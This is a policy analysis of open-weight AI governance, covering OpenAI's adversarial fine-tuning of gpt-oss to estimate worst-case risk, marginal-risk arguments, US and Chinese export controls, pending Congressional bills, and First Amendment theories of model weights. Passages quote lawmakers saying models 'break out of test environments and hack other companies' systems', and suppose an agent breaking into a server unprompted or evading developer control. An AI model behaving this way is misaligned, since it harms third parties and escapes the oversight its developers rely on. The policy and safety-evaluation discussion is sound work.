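A developer can also test a model before release by training it as an attacker would. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity. For biology, the researchers rewarded it for solving tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on puzzles in which the solver has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

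Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. The retrained model may have been slightly better at biology than other open models. OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights partly because of these results.

This kind of test answers the objection Mozilla and others raised against California's SB 1047, that nobody can predict what every modified copy will do, because the developer can build one of the most dangerous copies itself. But the test may understate the risk. Someone with better methods, more computing power or two more years may draw more dangerous capabilities from the same model, and the developer has an interest in finding that its model is safe to publish. For K3.1 Pro, the equivalent would be to train the model on the security material that Moonshot removed and repeat the exploit test. If the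 score returned to about 90% after a little cheap training, the filtering would have given almost no protection against a determined attacker.

### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

NTIA's test for a restriction was marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do. Everyone in the dispute accepts some version of this test, but the result depends heavily on what the release is compared with.

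According to Maier, Moonshot says it doesn't want open weights to extend the limit of what any model can do in cyberattacks, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. He adds that outsiders can't check this comparison because it uses Moonshot's own benchmark.

Even if it is true, it is the wrong comparison for many attackers, because a criminal who asks a closed model for an exploit may be refused, blocked by a filter or banned. The relevant alternative for that person is the best model already available for download. If that was K3, the release raised the success rate on Moonshot's test from 33% to 81%. The increase may be smaller, since Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was also available for download by then. K3's own refusals didn't offer much protection. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) quotes the joint American and British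 assessment, which found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits.

The danger a model poses also depends on its users' skill and resources, not only on its score. Webster points out that the Mythos discoveries Anthropic announced came from a skilled security team using the model with a great deal of computing power. An attacker would need similar expertise and resources, plus a motive, and would have to be someone who couldn't do the same damage with weaker models. Webster isn't sure such attackers exist. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports a similar argument from a senior engineer at Zhipu (Z.ai), who said that most people lack the computing power to run China's largest models at a threatening scale, while the United States has the power but also has better models. These arguments are reassuring about individuals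 with laptops, but less so about criminal groups that can rent a data centre for a week.

Marginal risk can also mislead when releases come quickly. If each developer compares its model with the last one, every increase in risk may look acceptable while the total keeps growing. A government has to consider the added risk when deciding whether to stop one release, and the total risk when planning its defences.

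### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models sets a rough limit on how long a restriction could keep an ability out of public hands. Researchers usually measure it in months, by asking how long ago a closed model first reached the score that an open model has now. Three estimates from 2026 differ partly because they measure different things:

- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated in July that the cyber abilities of leading open models were four to seven months behind those of the best closed ones, Hedlin reports. The gap had been six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.
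- Epoch AI, a research group, also measured cyber abilities. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published on 16 October, it put the gap at six to seven months.
- Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, used general benchmark scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, he calculated that on 3 December K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was about six months behind.

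Raschka measured general ability, and both cyber estimates came out before K3.1 Pro, so his figure doesn't show that open models have halved the gap in hacking since October. His comparison also leaves out closed models that the public can't use, such as Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched only for vetted organisations. The best model an ordinary attacker can use may therefore be more than three months behind the best hacking model in existence.

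In his *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024), Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote that rising costs and growing secrecy might lengthen the lag, but according to the British figures it has shortened. Cheung and Wang report that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which he thought put it two years behind. Chinese laboratories have evidently got closer in scores than in hardware, and distillation and published research may both have helped.

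Suppose the American government blocked the release of an American open model as good as the best closed ones. If foreign open models reached the same level three to seven months later, the ban would have delayed public access by that long. Banning each new generation could keep the public a few months behind permanently. But a ban on Ergo would have delayed access very little, because K3.1 Pro was already available and about three months ahead of it.

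The same numbers weaken NTIA's plan to use closed models as an early warning, because three to seven months leaves little time to act. BIS took eighteen months just to repeal a rule it had already said it wouldn't enforce.

### What a few months are worth

In cybersecurity, a few months can be valuable because a company with early access to a strong closed model can find and fix flaws in its software before attackers have an equally good model. That was the purpose of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Once users install a fix, a new model can't exploit that flaw on their machines, however capable it is.

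Open models can also help defenders. Moonshot argues that they let people check old code that rarely gets a security review, according to Maier. Hugging Face used a Chinese open model on its own hardware to investigate the break-in it suffered. Stout wants a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely. These arguments are reasonable, but they don't establish that defenders gain more than attackers overall. Someone has to write each fix, test it and install it on millions of machines, some of which nobody maintains. An attacker needs only one machine that is still vulnerable. The British institute accepts that open models trail but still warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", The Decoder reports.

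Between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their advanced models often showed more biological expertise than human experts, according to *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025). In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) expects biology to favour the attacker because defenders can't protect people from a new virus by sending out an update, as they can with software. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, which a weights file can't supply.

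A short delay is worth less against a biological threat for the same reason. If a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute, keeping a dangerous open model offline until a foreign one appears six months later does little good. So one country's ban looks least useful against the danger that most justifies it. To prevent that harm, a restriction would have to last for years and cover every capable supplier. Filtering has an advantage because each developer that removes the knowledge reduces the number of models that contain it, but a single developer that doesn't filter can still make the knowledge available.

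### Which points an American rule can reach

No American rule can recall K3.1 Pro, and a restriction on American publishers wouldn't stop the next Chinese model. An export control also wouldn't cover Americans who misuse a model within the United States. According to an essay on Just Security about open-source AI, developers would also have to check who their users were, which would end open access.

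The June order against Anthropic gives some idea of how foreign competitors respond to restrictions. The next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, and the day after that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its model as free from the risk of export controls. An article on Lawfare presents all three as responses to the order. A city can't build a model in two days, so the order probably affected the timing and advertising of these models more than their supply. Still, Saif Khan, quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open models over American frontier models, at least at the margin.

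Khawam argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. Two obvious candidates are the first upload and the supply of chips. An American rule can reach the first upload only if the developer is within American jurisdiction. On chips, BIS's November rule requires data centres to check who their customers are, including indirect owners, before renting out large amounts of advanced computing power. BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, because it didn't consider them the same threat.

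Chip controls can delay the development of a Chinese model, which no rule about publication can do. But they may also make Chinese companies more likely to publish the models they train. Webster notes that a laboratory short of chips struggles to serve customers and train its next model at the same time. If it publishes the weights, other companies can run the model on their own machines. Cheung and Wang add that Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to a model once they have its weights. This could weaken Nvidia's hold on the market, although Liang says it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

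So chip controls are better suited to delaying the most capable models than to stopping open releases. The usefulness of that delay depends on what defenders do with it.

### China's debate over closing its models

An American restriction would achieve much more if China had one too. Chinese officials have been discussing one since at least July, when the Commerce Ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that the options included even barring public release. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) describes a conflict between China's strategy of spreading its models and its worry about what the more advanced ones can do.

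Beijing has strong reasons to keep releases open. Cheung and Wang report that downloads of Chinese open models passed those of American ones for the first time in 2025. They cite a Chinese law professor who expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards too. Openness also helps companies win trust abroad. A product director at Zhipu said the company had to publish weights to enter the American market because many customers there wouldn't accept a Chinese company's hosted service. Inside China, banks, ministries and the military can run an open model offline on secret data without depending on a supplier that might cut them off.

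But not every Chinese company wants to publish its best work. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba held back the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 and then returned to publishing with Qwen 3.8, which Webster thinks had more to do with business than safety.

Chinese legal scholars have proposed something between a ban and full openness. At a court-convened meeting in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested that developers of ordinary open models should file a notice with regulators. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and models that affect national security would mostly stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of forbidden releases. It would include any model whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find flaws in computer systems. The last criterion, read literally, would cover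 K3.1 Pro.

On 16 October, a week before Moonshot's announcement, the Chinese government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. Companies could not export the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, or of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities. The draft also covers top-ranked general models, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). A threshold based on rank would move as models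 improve, unlike a fixed compute threshold.

The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The American rules have a similar exclusion for published material, and both are awkward to apply to a first upload. The ministry also promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that some first releases would need a licence, although an easy one to get. The draft treats hosted models in the opposite way to Lutnick's June order, leaving foreigners free to use Chinese models through websites and apps.

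In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw the draft as a possible shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open models. So far the shift is modest. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Some exporters had to start registering transfers immediately, but Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, eleven days before the consultation closed.

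Webster expects Beijing to stop open releases only if it sees a security risk that outweighs the benefits and that it can't reduce in other ways. He doubts that fear of dissidents will be the reason, because the state already watches what people do online. A major cyberattack carried out with a Chinese model is more likely to change officials' minds, especially if other countries blame China, as many did over Covid. A demonstration that a model can help make a pathogen is also more likely to change their minds, though they might respond by requiring filtering instead of ending open releases.

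He also thinks Beijing can wait. If the best Chinese models are about six months behind American ones, new dangers should appear in American models first, which gives Chinese officials time to block a release. This is the same idea as NTIA's early-warning plan, with American companies providing the warning, and it has the same weakness. By Raschka's December figure, the warning time has shrunk to about three months.

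## The bills in Congress that would require testing or permission before release

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring anyone to test a model or get permission before publishing its weights. Five proposals matter most for open models:

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) would make developers take part in a federal testing programme before releasing a model. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed it in September 2025.
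- The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would let the commerce secretary halt a dangerous model in an emergency. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four other House members, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).
- A draft by Anthropic, which Politico obtained in October 2026, would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model.
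- The SAFE AI Act would put government testers inside AI companies. Two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced it in the same week as the SAFE draft.

### Which models and developers the bills cover

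Biometric Update reports that S. 2938 covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model above the same threshold, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Some of the best open models may fall below the bills' threshold of 10^26 operations. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion of its parameters for each token. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Moonshot would have needed to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, ten times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Reinforcement learning adds more operations, but a model not far behind the best closed ones could apparently still fall outside both bills.

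FRONTIER would let a Commerce official raise the threshold but never lower it. This protects small developers from a regulator who wants to cover more of them. It also means that only Congress could lower the threshold if better training methods made a 10^25 model dangerous.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) has no exemption for small developers. It applies to anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a covered system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. FRONTIER has three tiers, and each adds to the duties of the one below:

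| Developer | Size test, over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | None | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report serious incidents to Commerce within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with Commerce |
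| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed evaluator, which reports at least every six months |

The licensed evaluators would judge whether a developer had reduced the risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The developer of an open-weight model could therefore count benefits that a closed model can't offer, such as letting a hospital keep its patients' data on its own machines.

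### Publishing weights as deployment

Neither bill exempts open models. S. 2938 defines "deploy" as giving people access to a system outside the developer's custody, "including by releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system".

FRONTIER's definition of "deploy" has the same effect without mentioning open source. It covers making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", and normally only people who have the weights can copy a model. FRONTIER also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification". If a company selling access to a closed model decided to release the weights, it would have to issue a new report that included the results of any risk assessments under its safety framework.

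Under the EAR, by contrast, publishing a file generally frees it from control.

### Who could stop a release

S. 2938 would require the developer of a covered model to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy before release and hand over whatever the department needed for it, which could include code, training data and weights. Anyone who released a covered model without doing this would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The bill would not let any official reject a model for being too dangerous.

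The department would then write a report on the model's risks, but the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that had cooperated could apparently publish a model that did badly. The department could still cause long delays, because it would be illegal to release a model while a request for materials was outstanding, and the bill doesn't limit how many requests officials can make. The bill also requires the department to recommend a permanent oversight system, including licensing requirements, within 360 days.

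FRONTIER has no general requirement for approval, but it would give the commerce secretary emergency power to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by helping someone develop or release a weapon, including a cyber weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by evading its developer's or user's control. Because the power covers development, the secretary could use it before a developer uploaded the weights.

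The bill is unclear about what happens when another model can already do the same harm. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", so an American developer could argue that anyone can get the same help by downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the bill excludes information the public can already find only if it is available "from a source other than a foundation model". That suggests the drafters wanted officials to compare a new release with libraries and websites, and to ignore other AI models. Under NTIA's marginal-risk test, officials would consider all of these. On the stricter reading, Chinese releases wouldn't help an American developer's legal case, even if they made blocking its model nearly pointless.

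FRONTIER would also limit the government by making the bill's emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An is-informed letter like the one Lutnick sent Anthropic in June would be unenforceable if it relied substantially on such a risk. Officials could still try to cite a different danger, such as use by foreign military intelligence, which was one of Lutnick's grounds.

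The two newest bills would go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that MONITOR would create a full licensing regime for advanced models, with independent organisations evaluating them. They think the regime would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

They report that SAFE would have government evaluators test models before a company released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. On this account, a developer wouldn't have to apply for permission to publish, so SAFE is not a licensing bill. The difference may be small in practice, since a developer would still have to wait for the tests and meet the standards. It would matter most after a model had passed, when the developer could presumably publish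 unless the secretary intervened, whereas under MONITOR it would need an official's approval.

A related House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security. It would also require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). As with early versions of SB 1047, a company could not publish a covered model's weights and still comply unless the requirement applied only to copies it controls.

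### How soon a court would rule

Under FRONTIER, the secretary would begin with a provisional order, which would take effect when the developer received it and last up to 45 days. Before issuing it, the secretary would normally have to notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip both steps if the danger was too immediate. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide.

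The secretary could then issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed on a new finding. The developer could ask a court to review the evidence only after the final order. The federal trial court in Washington would have to set a schedule within 10 days of the lawsuit. It could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order would normally stay in force during the case.

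A developer might therefore wait more than six weeks to get its case before a judge. Commerce withdrew its June order against Anthropic's models after 18 days, so a similar order could end before ordinary court review became available. There is an exception for claims that the emergency section or the secretary's authority is unconstitutional. It is less clear that the exception covers a developer who accepts that the section is valid but argues that a particular order violated its right to publish.

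FRONTIER would still have given Anthropic more protection than it had in June. The secretary would have had to explain the basis for the order, state the conditions for ending it, show Anthropic the evidence at a hearing and notify Congress within three days.

Anthropic's own draft bill would require the government to go to court before blocking a model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could block a release only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. FRONTIER uses the same thresholds, but Anthropic's draft would count only risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment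 to tell Commerce.

Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Commerce would then have to petition a federal court. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from *not* blocking it.

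That omission matters most for open weights. If the developer could publish while the judge was still deciding, a later order in Commerce's favor couldn't undo the release.

For publishers of weights, however, this is the most protective of the five proposals, because officials would have to convince a judge before they could stop a release. Anthropic didn't sign July's industry letter defending open weights, yet its draft would make it harder to block an open model than FRONTIER would. Hashim attributes the draft's caution to the company's having been targeted by the government.

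Critics also doubted the evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the companies they evaluated could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. FRONTIER would require evaluators of very large developers to have a government licence and show that they are independent of the industry.

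### A university lab's fine-tuned model

Suppose an American company publishes a model that it trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. A university lab downloads it, trains it further on research about rivers and floods, and posts the new version for anyone to use. The extra training takes 10^21 operations, or 1/200,000 of the original amount.

Under S. 2938, the lab's duties depend on whether it has "substantially" modified the model, which the bill gives no way to measure. The lab used very little computing power, but even fine-tuning that uses so little can change how a model behaves. If the change is substantial, the lab must join the Energy Department's programme before posting its version. The department may ask for the data used to train the model, most of which the lab has never seen. If the lab wrongly decides that the change isn't substantial and posts the model without joining, it faces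 a fine of at least $1 million a day.

S. 2938 requires the company that made the original model to put its own release through the programme, but doesn't make that company responsible for the lab's version. If that company is Chinese, the lab might be the only party that American officials could easily fine.

Under FRONTIER, the lab's position depends on how officials count computing power. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The drafters may have wanted to stop companies from staying below the threshold by splitting their own training into stages. But under a literal reading, the lab's version also counts as a frontier model, because its total is just over 2 × 10^26 operations. That probably makes the lab a frontier developer, although it could argue that it used only 10^21 operations itself.

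If the lab is a frontier developer, it is in the lowest tier. Its report would cover things like the model's intended uses, languages and restrictions, and any risk assessments the lab had made under a safety framework. The lab wouldn't need a framework, an auditor or anyone's approval. This would be a modest burden for a research group, although the maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million a day.

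If the secretary issued an emergency order against the company's original model, the order would by default also cover any model made by modifying its weights, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But it would bind only the company, its affiliates and successors, and people who know about the order and act together with them. If the lab downloaded the weights earlier and works independently, it would apparently not be bound, even though the order covers its model. A website that kept distributing the original for the company after learning of the order would be more likely to be bound. Anyone bound by an order who wilfully violated it could go to prison for up to 10 years.

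To stop the lab, the secretary would probably have to send it a separate order, and could do so only if the lab is a frontier developer. So if the bill is read in the way that exempts the lab from reporting, the secretary also couldn't use the emergency power on its model. The bill tells Commerce to define "substantial modification" within 180 days, but that definition alone wouldn't settle whose computing power counts.

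Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to persuade a judge that the lab's model posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. That seems very unlikely for a model about floods, unless the extra training had also removed safeguards from a very dangerous original model. Under MONITOR, the main question would be whether the lab's version counted as a new model needing its own approval. If so, every university that fine-tuned a covered model would need an official's permission to share the result.

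Hashim and colleagues say SAFE would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This appears narrower than liability for every misuse, since a criminal who tells a model to attack a bank intends the attack. But suppose the lab's version is running as an agent and breaks into another organisation's server without being told to. If the law still treats it as the original company's model, the company pays for behaviour that the lab's training may have caused. If the law treats it as the lab's model, a small research group could owe damages for abilities it did not create. Either rule would discourage someone from publishing, but holding the original company liable would have the greater effect, because the company can't know who will modify its model or how.

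### The sponsors' reasons and the open-source objections

Most of the sponsors' published reasons concern AI companies that write their own safety rules or lose control of their models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies police themselves while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Maloy wants developers to show that they have "done their homework" before a system goes into wide use. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff argues for independent monitors inside AI companies and compares the situation to Congress's failure to regulate social media.

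Obernolte emphasises clear rules for developers and continued American leadership, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The stated purpose of S. 2938 is to give Congress test results to base later regulation on. This partly addresses NTIA's 2024 complaint that there was too little evidence to decide whether to restrict open weights.

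These reasons are mainly about large laboratories, but they don't justify exempting open models. If a model can break out of its developer's test environment, publishing it lets other people run it with no containment.

Open developers could object to these bills as they did to SB 1047, arguing that they would be liable for what strangers did with their models and couldn't test every modified version. The industry letter's warning about driving innovation overseas also applies, since none of these bills would give American officials much practical power over a company publishing from China.

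These objections are strongest against MONITOR, which would require an official's approval before publication, and S. 2938, whose minimum fine could ruin a small developer. They are much weaker against FRONTIER's lowest tier, which calls for a report similar to the documentation many open developers already publish. FRONTIER's emergency power is a more serious concern, but a developer would face it only after at least a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophe.

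Safety advocates have their own objections to the weaker bills. FRONTIER would require outside assessments of only the very largest developers, so a smaller company could publish a dangerous open model without one. The emergency power would then help only if officials learned of the danger before the upload. SAFE's tests are meant to find such dangers in time, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. By comparison, Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro just over three months after it announced K3.

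### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Hawley introduced S. 2938 in 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A year later, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill of theirs, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

Other senators were negotiating a separate agreement that September. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A Senate aide and a lobbyist described a "duty of care" in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This duty would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*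 that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. By 4 December, Hashim and colleagues counted three "serious frontier AI bills": SAFE, MONITOR and a revised FRONTIER.

Trahan released the revised FRONTIER without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, though she said they were still talking. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as safety reports, audits and incident reporting. Hashim and colleagues say that none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws, and that FRONTIER still contains no binding federal safety standards.

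Anthropic's draft bill had no sponsor in Congress when it leaked. After the criticism, the company said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, conceded that the section overriding state laws was "not precise enough".

SAFE is still a discussion draft, but it is the only one of the three current bills with sponsors from both parties. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, which Democrats will control. The White House hasn't waited for Congress and has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

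## Whether model weights are speech

If one of these bills became law and stopped a developer from publishing a model, the developer would probably sue and argue that a weights file is speech. No court appears to have ruled on that argument, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, calls the answer unclear. A weights file resembles several things that courts treat differently: a program that makes a computer do something, a set of statistics about human writing, the result of a developer's choices about what to include, and a tool that people use to get information. Legal writers have built a separate theory on each resemblance.

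### Weights as instructions to a machine

When NTIA asked for comments on open weights in 2024, a group led by Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology cited the encryption cases to warn that export controls on publishing weights might be unconstitutional. Rozenshtein disagreed. He accepts that source code can be speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other, but he argues that people usually share weights so that a computer can run the model rather than to explain ideas.

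The Sixth Circuit protected source code in *Junger* because it conveys ideas about programming. Rozenshtein answers with an example from Orin Kerr. The best way to explain how a new padlock works may be to hand someone one and let them take it apart, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. Everything conveys information about itself, so conveying that kind of information can't be enough to make something speech. Rozenshtein would ask whether a file's expressive role outweighs its functional one. He admits there is no clear dividing line, but thinks weights fall well on the non-speech side.

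In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) agree that weights are mainly functional and call publishing them conduct. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) use the example of a skyscraper. Its plans communicate ideas to engineers and masons, but the First Amendment doesn't protect its lift shafts and fire exits. Mark and Scher would protect the algorithms for training and running a model, which engineers write, discuss and teach, but not the weights, because nobody discusses a model parameter by parameter.

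These writers also compare weights to object code, but they overstate how settled the law on it is. Mark and Scher say the Ninth Circuit denied object code protection in *Bernstein*, but the judges left that question open. Rozenshtein says courts have avoided treating it as protected expression, but the Second Circuit said in *Corley* that object code can be speech, after evidence that experienced programmers can read it. Weights might still not qualify as speech under *Corley*, since no engineer can read them the way programmers read object code.

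A better objection to Rozenshtein's view is that weights are scientific data. Like weights, the raw output of a seismograph teaches a reader little, yet the First Amendment may well protect a scientist who publishes it. Rozenshtein replies that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something, not to learn about the world.

### Weights as a record of speech

Paradis (2024) argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that weights deserve more protection than the algorithms that use them. He treats algorithms as instructions. Courts have allowed the government to punish people for spreading some kinds of instructions, such as how to evade tax or make illegal drugs, and have usually applied intermediate scrutiny. He argues that weights are data. In a language model, they represent a huge body of human writing, which is pure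 speech, and developers choose that writing carefully. If both the writing and the selection are expressive, he sees no reason to give the model less protection than its parts.

His best evidence is that a model can express a point of view. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. Chinese developers remove politically unwelcome material from their training data because their government wants models to express ideas it approves of.

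But the distinction between data and instructions can't settle whether weights are speech. Weights are data in a computer scientist's sense, and they also determine what the computer does. Many language models run on nearly the same short program, and the weights make one good at Latin and another good at writing exploits.

Also, something made from speech isn't necessarily speech. A spam filter may learn entirely from people's emails, but few would call the filter a message. Paradis asks when speech encoded into a model loses its protection. One possible answer is that it does so once the model gives users new text and they can no longer extract the original works.

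The theory is also weakest for some of the models that worry governments most. Paradis limits it to language models and assumes that a model of protein folding would get only the protection that scientific data gets. President Biden's 2023 order set its lowest reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences. Even a language model's weights don't come entirely from human writing. Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, for example, came partly from security exercises late in its training, which are hard to describe as compiling other people's speech.

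### Developers as editors

Another theory treats the developer as an editor. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. The majority said choosing and arranging other people's posts is expressive, even when algorithms carry out the choices. That statement was guidance for the lower courts and not strictly necessary to the ruling. The justices didn't decide whether such laws face strict scrutiny.

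In *AI + 1A*, written for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that AI companies make the same kind of choices when they select training data, set objectives and decide what a model should refuse. In early 2024, Google's image generator drew Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. Barthold points out that people blamed Google because they understood that it controlled what its model produced.

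Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, applies a related argument to making a model. In *303 Creative v. Elenis*, the Supreme Court held that Colorado couldn't force a web designer to create wedding websites for same-sex couples. Özden argues that the Pentagon's demands would similarly have forced Anthropic to create new Claude models that would assist with mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic trains Claude on a written set of principles, so making a model involves expressing values. If that is right, publishing the finished weights might be expressive too.

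Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein give the main reply in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They say developers design these systems to produce almost any statement, including ones that nobody at the company knows or believes to be true. ChatGPT can describe how the western corn rootworm mates, though OpenAI's engineers probably don't know, and it can call Paul the best Beatle even if they all prefer John. They argue that neither these answers nor the weights that produce them are a message from the developer or the user.

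Barthold answers that an editor needn't have a single message. In *Hurley*, a 1995 case about a St Patrick's Day parade in Boston, the Supreme Court protected organisers who had combined many voices without editing each one. No librarian knows every opinion in the library, and Jackson Pollock didn't know where each drop of paint would land. These are good answers to the claim that a developer must foresee every output, but they are less persuasive for the weights. Library visitors read books the librarian chose, while a model's users mostly read text that didn't exist when the developer published the weights.

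How much the editorial theory helps a developer depends on the law. An order that every model must be politically neutral would override choices like those in *Moody*. A rule that developers must remove information about pathogens from their training data would also interfere with what developers select, though for a different reason. A licence requirement for models trained with more than 10^26 operations would apply regardless of what the developer had selected. Paradis would still object, because he compares limits on a model's size to limits on an image's resolution.

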